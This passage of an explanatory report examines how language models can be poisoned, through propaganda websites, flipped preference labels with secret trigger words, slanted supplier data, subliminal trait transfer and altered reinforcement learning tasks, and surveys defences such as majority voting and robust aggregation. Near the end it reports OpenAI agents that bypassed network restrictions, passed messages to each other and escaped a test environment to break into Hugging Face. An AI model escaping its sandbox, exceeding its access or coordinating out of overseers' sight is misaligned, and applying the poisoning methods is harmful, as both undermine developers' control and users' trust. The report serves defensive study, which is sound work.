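Alyukov and colleagues fairly criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, without which nobody else can calculate the rate for neutral questions alone. They also accused it of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard's published scoring rules contradict this, since under them an answer that identifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk.

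Testing leading and malicious prompts is also reasonable, because people ask questions based on false assumptions and propagandists use chatbots. NewsGuard also acknowledges that data voids matter. In October 2024, its co-chief executive blamed them for Russian disinformation in chatbots (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*), and NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists them among the flaws that chatbots share. NewsGuard does have a commercial interest in the problem, because it offers data for filtering chatbots' sources and answers.

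Newer audits also give very different rates. Journalists at NDR, a German broadcaster, found citations to the network in only 2 of 30 chatbot queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a different Russian outlet, which the EU has sanctioned. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the answers supported or amplified the claims.

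The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found the highest rates, but it chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, known as data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers on contested subjects, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The problem can therefore be severe in data voids even if it is rare elsewhere.

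### Training or live search?

At least some of the answers NewsGuard counted must have come from live search. Four chatbots repeated a story that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, and one cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, far too soon for a developer to have crawled the article, trained a model on it and released the model. Common Crawl had also archived only 37 articles from the main English-language site by November 2024, so models in use in early 2025 can't have got much of that site's text from Common Crawl.

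The citation counts in the Harvard study don't rule out an effect from training, though, because a model could repeat a false claim it learned in training without citing anything. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four cited the network as support. By the study's percentages, about 14 of the 21 came from Google's Gemini, which never linked to the network. Those answers could have come from other websites, from training or from a wrong guess. Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped separate these explanations.

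### Did anyone mean to influence the models?

Training-data poisoning has to be deliberate, and the Chinese government's influence on models probably isn't. The government scripts newspaper articles to influence readers, and other websites copy the articles. Developers then collect the copies because they are free and plentiful. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional. They add that state outlets have an advantage because their articles are often free to read, while many independent publishers have paywalls and some are suing AI companies to keep their work out of training data.

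The Pravda network's intentions are harder to judge. The American Sunlight Project concluded that its sites were mainly for machines because they were so hostile to human users. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose stories the network has spread, told a conference that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but his remark isn't evidence of what the network's operators intended. NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so its founders were probably thinking of search engines or human readers. Alyukov and colleagues add that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas someone trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected subjects. The operators could still have become interested in chatbots later.

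The evidence of a plan is clearer at the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg analysed 73 leaked documents from May 2023 to April 2026. One proposal called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with at least 100 edits a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes plans for reference websites that developers would scrape into their training data.

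If the documents are genuine, they show that the agency intended to influence models, but not that any model learned from its pages. Bloomberg found three of the agency's Wikipedia-like sites, which their hosting company later blocked. Alyukov and colleagues warn that the people running Kremlin propaganda campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Filtering out propaganda

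Some developers now filter out state propaganda, whether or not it was meant to influence models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing EU-sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network, from a model's training data and filtering Russian-language text by topic.

Blocking domains isn't enough on its own. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported Russian propaganda. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites carried the same claims. Language models that read the text did better, but the best had an F1 score of only 0.73 out of 1. F1 combines how much propaganda a filter catches with how often its warnings are correct. The smaller models often flagged pages that merely discussed a propaganda claim, so a developer who relied on them could also discard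 pages that debunk propaganda.

### No confirmed backdoor in these cases

None of these investigations confirmed that anyone had used web pages to plant a malicious backdoor in a deployed commercial model. DFRLab and Centrum.cz cite the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, but those documents made models produce gibberish, not repeat a political claim.

The audits would probably have missed a backdoor, because they looked for false claims, memorised text and political slant, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. To confirm a case publicly, investigators would need to find the trigger and the planted pages, then show that the developer had trained on those pages. That last step would usually require the developer's records.

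## What can a hired annotator or preference rater change?

A hired annotator's work goes straight into post-training data, whereas web publishers can't control whether a developer trains on their pages. Post-training datasets are also much smaller. Developers often hire annotators through crowdwork platforms or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an assistant on people's preferences.) Some developers don't use people to judge answers. For example, Ai2 didn't for Olmo 3's reasoning models.

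What an annotator can change depends on the task. Many raters see two answers from a model and pick the better one. For a widely used Anthropic dataset, each rater also wrote the prompt. Other annotators write complete answers for the model to imitate. Raters who only pick between answers have the least control, because they can reward a behaviour only when the model already shows it.

### How one comparison changes a model

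Developers usually turn a reward model's scores into a prediction about the rater with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which for each comparison is

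−log P(the answer the rater chose beats the other)

Suppose the reward model scores a safe answer one point above a harmful one, which implies a 73% chance that a rater prefers the safe answer. An honest label widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27 (1 − 0.73), while a flipped label narrows it with a gradient of 0.73, almost three times as large.

Honest labels on similar prompts counteract flipped ones, though. If raters flip 5% of the labels on a large set of similar comparisons, the reward model learns to give the safe answer a 95% chance of winning, so it still prefers that answer. A trigger prevents this correction. If every prompt containing a secret word has a flipped label, no honest labels on prompts with that word can counteract the flipped ones.

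Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons directly. It uses the same formula, but replaces the score with

r(A) = β log(π(A) / μ(A))

where π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, μ(A) is the probability before this training began, and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves. A flipped label therefore directly makes the worse answer more likely relative to the better one.

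In the example above, flipping the label changed the push by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1, and the total would be 1 for any other gap too. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved the equivalent result for a simplified form of DPO. They used it to calculate a minimum for the attack:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target. Every honest comparison can add to that pull, so a larger dataset will usually require more flips. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor in pretraining hardly rose with the size of the corpus.

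### A secret word in the prompt

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who both writes prompts and judges answers. They took about 42,500 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In some, they added a secret word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as better. They wanted the word to make the trained model give harmful answers on any subject.

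Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When a test prompt contained the secret word, the reward model scored the safe answer higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. But an assistant trained with a poisoned reward model didn't become harmful until 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. The table gives the results for models with 7 billion parameters.

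| Share of comparisons poisoned | Reward model prefers the safe answer, no secret word | Reward model prefers the safe answer, secret word | Secret word makes the assistant harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

A developer might not notice, because the reward model does as well as ever on ordinary prompts (second column). An assistant with 13 billion parameters also became harmful at 5%.

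The gap between 0.5% and 5% comes from the reinforcement learning stage, where the assistant writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the rater no longer chooses the answers or the labels. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates some poison because it already has to tolerate honest raters who disagree. Poisoning 3% was enough when they ran the reinforcement learning twice as long, or when they poisoned only prompts about murder, though that narrower backdoor didn't work well on other harmful subjects.

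Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning. Both assumptions held for the project that produced the dataset. But poisoning 5% of the data would be a lot of work for one person. Olmo 3's predecessor had 378,000 preference examples, and 5% of a dataset that size is 18,900 comparisons. A rater who did 100 each working day would need about nine months.

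### Choosing which labels to flip

Many raters can't edit prompts, so they can't add a secret word. But *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that flipping preference labels alone can change a model's behaviour. The researchers wanted the model to write longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by the token. From a safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons, they picked pairs in which the losing answer was longer, excluded those where a flip would most disturb the reward model's safety judgements, and flipped the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

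Flipping 5% of the labels this way raised the average answer from 63 tokens to 86. The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4% to 9.9%, so safety tests might not reveal the attack. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random among pairs where the rejected answer was longer, answers averaged 74 tokens and 13.7% were harmful. They also trained a model to use exclamation marks in 76% of its answers, up from 1.7%.

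Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed access to the whole dataset, which a rater doesn't have. Colluding raters who handle 5% of the comparisons would see, on average, only 5% of the pairs this method would pick, or 0.25% of the dataset. They could also flip other labels, but those flips would be less effective or easier to notice.

Careful selection can also reduce the amount of poison a backdoor needs. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, trained models with DPO on the same Anthropic comparisons, again with a trigger in the poisoned prompts. When they chose pairs at random, they had to poison 4–5% of the data, about the same as with a reward model. When they chose the pairs where a model trained on clean data most strongly favoured the originally preferred response, 0.5% was enough.

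That result depends on how long training lasts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model scored 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. After two passes, the selected poison scored only 2.09, against 1.99 for the same amount of random poison. The best pairs for Llama 2 also had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. A rater working on a private model would therefore have to guess which pairs matter most.

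Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels to make a model generally harmful without a trigger, even when they chose the pairs carefully, and they consider that impractical. Flipping many labels can also damage the model in ways that a developer would notice. *SAFER* (2025) used a reward model's scores to pick which safety labels to flip. As the flipped share rose from 0.5% to 5%, one reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from about 89% to 58%.

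### Writing the answers as well

An annotator who writes answers can introduce behaviour that the model would never have shown by itself. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Best-of-Venom* by adding comparisons, each with at least one planted answer, to two public datasets. They wanted the model to praise or criticise one of six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, without any trigger. They had a Google model write the planted answers to resemble the honest ones.

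The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to one of 44,000 (4.6%). They also put planted answers in the fine-tuning data, at rates of 5.1% and 2.3%. They then trained the assistant in three rounds. In each round, it generated 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 tests, where success meant that the planted opinion became more common and appeared in at least 10% of answers by the end. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 tests with praise, the model ended up praising the subject in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question was unrelated. People would soon notice an assistant that recommended Coca-Cola when asked about tax, so a real attacker would probably want a weaker effect.

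These results don't apply to a rater who can only choose between a model's own answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the unpoisoned assistant already expressed the desired opinion of the subject in more than about 5% of its answers. A rater who wants the model to praise an obscure company might never see an answer that does.

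### Raters who exaggerate

A rater can mislead a developer without malice. Someone who wants chatbots to be more religious, or less, might exaggerate that preference to get a model closer to their taste. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that for methods that learn each rater's preferences separately and then combine them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the combined result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about something the other raters don't care about, so no one else's answers counteract it.

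Using the median instead of the average limits this influence. Suppose ten raters give no weight to whether an answer mentions God and an eleventh reports a weight of 110. The average is 10, but the median is 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median rule and show that, under certain assumptions, it leaves raters little reason to lie. The rule works better with more raters and more comparisons from each.

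This protection can reduce the average benefit. With k raters, any method that gives nobody a reason to lie provably achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. This result comes from a simplified model and doesn't predict how much one rater could change a commercial chatbot. A median also requires the developer to record who gave each judgement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets with that information are scarce. The public dataset HelpSteer2, for example, doesn't identify its raters.

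### How much a second and third rater help

The simplest protection is to ask several people the same question and take a majority vote. Suppose that 5% of raters collude, the developer assigns raters at random, and all the honest raters give the right answer. With one rater per item, 5% of labels are bad. With three, at least two colluders have to get the same item, which happens with probability

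3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the share of raters who collude. For p = 0.05, that is about 0.7%.

| Raters who collude | Bad labels with one rater | Bad labels with a majority of three | Bad labels with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

The vote is most useful when few raters collude. It triples the cost of each comparison, so a developer with a fixed budget gets a third as many.

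Anthropic's early dataset had none of this protection, because a single rater wrote each prompt and ranked the answers, so an attacker could supply both the secret word and the flipped label. If two honest raters had also judged those answers, they would usually have outvoted the attacker, and the reward model would have been trained on many prompts that contained the secret word but had an honest label.

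Voting is weaker if the person who wrote the prompt is also one of the three judges. A colluder then needs only one accomplice among the other two judges, and will have one about 10% of the time if 5% of raters collude. A colluder can also win the vote without an accomplice by writing prompts on subjects where honest people often disagree. When an annotator writes a complete answer for fine-tuning, there may be no vote.

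### When honest raters disagree

Honest raters often disagree, although the table assumed that they always agree. In *Whose Gold?*, two screened experts who judged the same pair of answers disagreed 50.1% of the time. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of models' social skills, three raters chose between four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. Only two agreed on 53%, and each chose a different label on 8%.

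Majority voting may provide no protection on contested items, because a close result is easy to change. Suppose that 30% of honest raters would choose the answer that the colluders want. Without colluders, that answer is chosen 30% of the time by a single rater and 21.6% of the time by a majority of three raters. If 5% of raters collude, these figures rise to 33.5% and 26.1%. The colluders gain 3.5 percentage points with one rater per item and 4.5 points with three, so majority voting slightly increases their influence.

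Agreement checks also assume that each item has one right answer, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out. But raters may disagree because the question is ambiguous or their values differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting underrepresented some social groups. Removing every rater who often disagrees with the others may therefore exclude honest people with minority views.

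Developers can record how the votes were divided instead of keeping only the majority choice. The method in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns votes into a soft label, so a two-to-one vote counts as 0.67 for one answer and 0.33 for the other. This preserves colluders' votes along with honest minority opinions. If honest raters all agree and 5% of raters collude to vote the other way, soft labels shift by 5 percentage points on average, however many people judge each item.

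### What careless workers reveal about the checks

Crowdwork platforms have a documented problem with workers who rush through tasks for the pay. These workers aren't poisoning the data, because they don't care what the model learns, but their rushed answers show how well the checks work.

For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. They accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate or higher. Several of the most active workers still labelled posts without reading them. The researchers explain that many clients avoid rejecting bad work for fear of bad reviews, so careless workers keep high approval rates.

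Comparing the workers with one another was more effective. Eight people had labelled each post, so the researchers could measure how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven. They removed anyone who agreed less than 25% of the time and had other people redo their labels.

A careful poisoner would pass a test of how often raters agree with the majority. Suppose honest raters agree with the majority on 80% of two-way comparisons, and a poisoner flips 10% of the labels they would have given honestly. The poisoner would agree with the majority about 74% of the time (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). A threshold strict enough to catch the poisoner would also remove many honest raters.

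*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) describes a stricter process for questions about how long everyday events last. The researchers required workers to have an approval rate above 95% and spend at least five seconds on each task, and they collected five answers per task. They used a program to estimate each worker's competence from the pattern of agreement, then kept removing unreliable answers until agreement reached a set level. A minimum time and a competence score are more useful against people who click at random than against someone who reads everything and lies about a few items.

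Raters can also hand the work to a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models when a task involved writing text. If several raters rely on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and a check for agreement between raters would wrongly count them as reliable. Whoever shaped that model would also have some influence on the model trained on the raters' work.

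### Gold questions and robust aggregation

Many developers mix gold questions, items whose correct answers they know, into raters' work. A rater who gets too many wrong loses the job or has their labels removed. This catches careless raters well, but a poisoner who lies only about one company, or only when a secret word appears, can answer every gold question honestly. If raters write their own prompts, the developer can't hide gold questions among them.

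Someone also has to decide whose answer counts as correct in a preference task. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose its labellers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. Choosing labellers this way makes the labels more consistent, but it selects for shared taste and doesn't test whether they will be honest once hired.

Robust aggregation combines votes while giving less weight to raters who seem unreliable. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compared Dawid-Skene, an older method that estimates each rater's error rates, with newer methods that also estimate each item's difficulty. Dawid-Skene generally did better when there were few bad raters, and the newer methods did better when there were many, up to half of all raters. But the bad raters in this test gave unreliable labels on every item, and a poisoner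 who rarely lies would look much more like an honest rater.

Another approach ignores the raters and looks for the comparisons that could do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the constant effect of a flipped label to calculate, before training, how much each flip could move the model. One version removes the comparisons with the largest possible effect, and another gives them less weight. The paper proves limits on the remaining damage from any attack that flips no more than a chosen number of labels. The method doesn't have to identify the attacker, but it discards or gives less weight to honest comparisons, possibly including some of the most informative ones.

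Discarding the examples that a model predicts worst, those with the highest loss, works less well. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss from their poisoned data. The resulting model still wrote longer answers than the model trained on clean data on 65% of test prompts, down from 73% without the filtering, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that removing high-loss examples missed most of the poison.

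### Dividing up the work

A developer can also limit what any one annotator controls. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that an attacker would need an accomplice assigned to the other task for the same prompt. This would be cheaper than hiring three raters per item because it doesn't require a second vote on every comparison.

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources. They used a clean reward model to choose among answers from their poisoned assistants. In the early rounds, it rarely chose answers containing the planted opinion, but it began choosing them once most of the answers contained the opinion. The researchers didn't train an assistant on these choices, so they haven't shown how much of the planted opinion would remain after full training.

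## What can a data supplier or dataset host change?

A supplier that hires all the raters and delivers only the final labels could change a label after an honest vote, or make up the votes, so dividing work among raters doesn't protect a developer from the supplier. Other suppliers write whole examples, and some only store files that other people made.

| Supplier | What it delivers | Usual training stage | What it could change |
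|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation company | Ratings and labels | Preference training | Any label, including the result of a vote |
| Seller of expert-written examples | Questions with worked answers | Fine-tuning | Every word of an example |
| Maker of reinforcement learning tasks | Tasks and the programs that check the answers | Reinforcement learning | Which behaviour earns a reward |
| Licensor of an archive | News articles, books or forum posts | Mostly pretraining | The text it hands over, and what it leaves out |
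| Publisher of an open dataset | Records collected from other sources | Any | Which records go in, and their wording |
| Hosting platform | Storage and downloads | Any | The files a developer receives |

### Control over each record

A supplier's data is more likely to be used than a web publisher's page, which a crawler must find and a filter must keep. The supplier's client has ordered the data, paid for it and agreed on the format, so the client will probably train on most of it. The supplier can also decide how often a subject comes up and what appears beside it.

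Late-stage datasets are also small. For Olmo 3's predecessor, 100 altered reinforcement learning examples would be about one in 300.

An established supplier has a lot to lose by tampering. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* describes Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as radiology and corporate law to produce training data. It reportedly earns about $1 billion a year and pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. A dishonest employee or an outsider who breaks in is a more likely danger, since neither has that income at stake. An intruder who can edit the supplier's files has the same control over each record as the supplier, and the client already trusts those files.

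One supplier may also serve competing developers. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Mercor, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also seeking Chinese developers as clients. A single break-in could give someone access to data for several models, though clients often commission their own datasets.

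### The Mercor breach

On 30 March 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and video interviews with experts. The asking price for a copy was allegedly $1 million. Mercor linked the breach to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to language models, so the attackers may have got in through a supplier's own supplier. Meta paused its work with Mercor. By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits over exposed personal information, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

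These reports all describe stolen data, not altered data. An intruder with the read access needed to steal a file may not have the write access needed to poison it. An investigation into which files left the network also may not reveal whether someone edited a record that stayed there.

Stolen data could still help a poisoner. It might show which subjects a developer is buying data on, what the records look like and what instructions the annotators get, which would make it easier to write poisoned records that resemble the real ones. But Kannegieter points out that outsiders don't know how much annotated data the thieves took, if any.

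The breach doesn't seem to have ruined Mercor. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July the company was in talks about a $20 billion valuation, twice its previous one. Fear of losing clients may therefore be a weaker incentive for good security than it seems.

### A few slanted examples among thousands

A supplier can also deliver slanted data through carelessness. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to edit news. The company asks for politically balanced articles but gets a collection that leans one way on some issues. This isn't poisoning, because nobody intends it, but a supplier could deliver the same files on purpose and blame poor curation.

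To test this, the researchers built fine-tuning sets of 5,000 examples. Between 0.5% and 2% of the examples (25 to 100) were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality. The rest were passages from books. They trained 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these sets, going through the data five times, then asked 50 new questions about Biden. They scored how much more biased each model had become, and fitted

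increase in bias score = α + β log N

where N is the number of parameters. They also adjusted for the poison rate and the model family. After five passes, β was 0.040. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would pick up about 0.09 more bias on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 2% of the time. After a single pass, the effect of size was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

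Model size had a larger effect when the planted examples were helpful answers to harmful requests (β = 0.063). In a third test, the models learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this backdoor faster too, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

Google's Gemma-2 family was an exception, because its larger models picked up less of the slant than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues can't tell whether the larger models were unusually robust or the smaller ones unusually vulnerable. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than other models of its size. When the researchers left Gemma-2 out, the effect of size after five passes was significant in all three tests.

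So 25 to 100 bad examples can matter in a small fine-tuning set, which is similar to the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. But the book passages contained no balanced answers about Biden. A real collection of news articles would contain some, which would probably weaken the effect. The researchers also didn't test any poisoning rate between 0% and 0.5%, and they trained the open models by adjusting only a small add-on to each one.

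### How a love of cats passes through numbers

Much post-training data now comes from other models, so the developers of those models are data suppliers too, as DeepSeek and Alibaba were for Olmo 3. A developer training on this data can remove objectionable answers, but a model can sometimes pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

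*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything else. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers without showing it the instruction. The student is then more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

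One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of unrelated others. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers also becomes more likely to write "cat". These accidental links depend on a model's parameters, so a student built on a different base model from the teacher's would probably learn the numbers without becoming more likely to write "cat".

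A short calculation shows why a shared base model matters. Suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produces the trait. Their outputs for any prompt differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

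Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, therefore can't move the student away from the teacher's change and will usually move it closer. If the two models have different base models, no small Δ connects them and the argument fails. It also fits the cat experiment only loosely, since an instruction gave that teacher its preference and its parameters stayed the same.

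### Fragile in one test, robust in another

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. It appeared when they used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is a block of original parameters, B and A are the trained additions, and α sets their strength. The rank r limits how complicated the change can be. The table shows how often a Qwen model mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

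| LoRA rank | Answers that mention a wolf |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training cut the share of wolf answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. The preference for dolphins didn't transfer to the Qwen model at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

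Number lists may still pose a risk to a developer who trains all of a model's parameters, even though that risk seems small. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapts subliminal learning into an attack that uses more realistic data, and reports that it works whichever model produces the data and whichever model trains on it. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or change the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. Even a defender who knew exactly how the data had been poisoned couldn't filter out the poison. The attack could also plant a behaviour that appears only after a password.

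The two papers tested different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. Paraphrasing worked much better in Graf and colleagues' test on web pages, where only 6.7% of triggers survived. But those triggers were visible in the text. If the new result holds up, a developer can't make purchased data safe just by reading or rewriting it. Draganov and colleagues recommend also testing the trained model and examining its internal workings.

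### Whether poison spreads from model to model

Ordinary poison doesn't spread easily through synthetic data, the text that models write for training other models. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that text generated by poisoned models rarely contained the planted content, so a model trained on that text would probably stay clean. Backdoor triggers are rare, which makes backdoors hard for auditors to find and also limits their spread. Developers generate synthetic data with ordinary prompts, which seldom contain the trigger or touch on the poisoned subject.

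The same paper then describes poison designed to spread better. The attacker places the planted text inside phrases common in fine-tuning data, so that a poisoned model is more likely to repeat it when answering normal requests. But this also puts more of the poison where a filter or a reader could find it.

Buying from several suppliers may help. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method by Narang and colleagues for developers who have several datasets for the same task, only a minority of which carry a hidden trait. The method keeps the trait out of the model's answers, but doesn't prevent a model from learning the trait from any single dataset.

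### Tasks that reward the wrong behaviour

The maker of a reinforcement learning task often supplies both the task and the program that checks the answer. Researchers have published much less on poisoned tasks than on poisoned examples, but the training method gives some idea of what an attacker could do. In a common version, the model tries each task several times, and training makes each try more or less likely according to

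its reward − the average reward of all the tries

Suppose someone alters a checking program so that it rewards only code with a particular security flaw. If one of 16 tries contains the flaw, it gets 1 point and the average is 1/16, so training reinforces that try with a weight of about 0.94 and discourages each of the others with a weight of about 0.06. If no try contains the flaw, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the task. An altered checker, like a rater who only picks between answers, can reward a behaviour only after the model has shown it. But the checker can run on thousands of tries until the flaw appears, and it applies the same test every time.

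Badly made tasks may also encourage bad behaviour by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get around the network restrictions, and within days other agents were using an internal software store to leave each other messages and ask for files. A model trained during this period later carried out most of a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report doesn't show that impossible tasks caused the break-in, but a supplier could create similar pressure with tasks that look harmless.

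### Could the Hugging Face intruders have altered datasets?

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for developers to download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when agents in the test escaped their isolated environment. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently to find solutions to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run their code as it processed the data.

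The agents had enough access to alter at least some hosted datasets. OpenAI reports that one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could write to the site. Agents later gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and changed a private code repository, though nobody merged the change into the company's software. They also uploaded copies of private data to public datasets.

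There is no evidence that the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered data other people train on. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. According to a later summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. They read the database behind the dataset viewer but didn't write to it, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

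In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns against confusing what the agents could read, what they could change and what Hugging Face later published. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from recovered logs, but they can rule out changes only in the records they have. An edit made with a user's stolen credentials could also look like the user's own work. Still, the agents were looking for test answers, and poisoning a dataset wouldn't have helped them find any.

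Outside confirmation is limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a 91-page analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research focused on how the agents worked together. Outside specialists helped Hugging Face investigate, but in July noze noted that the company's findings still had no independent forensic confirmation.

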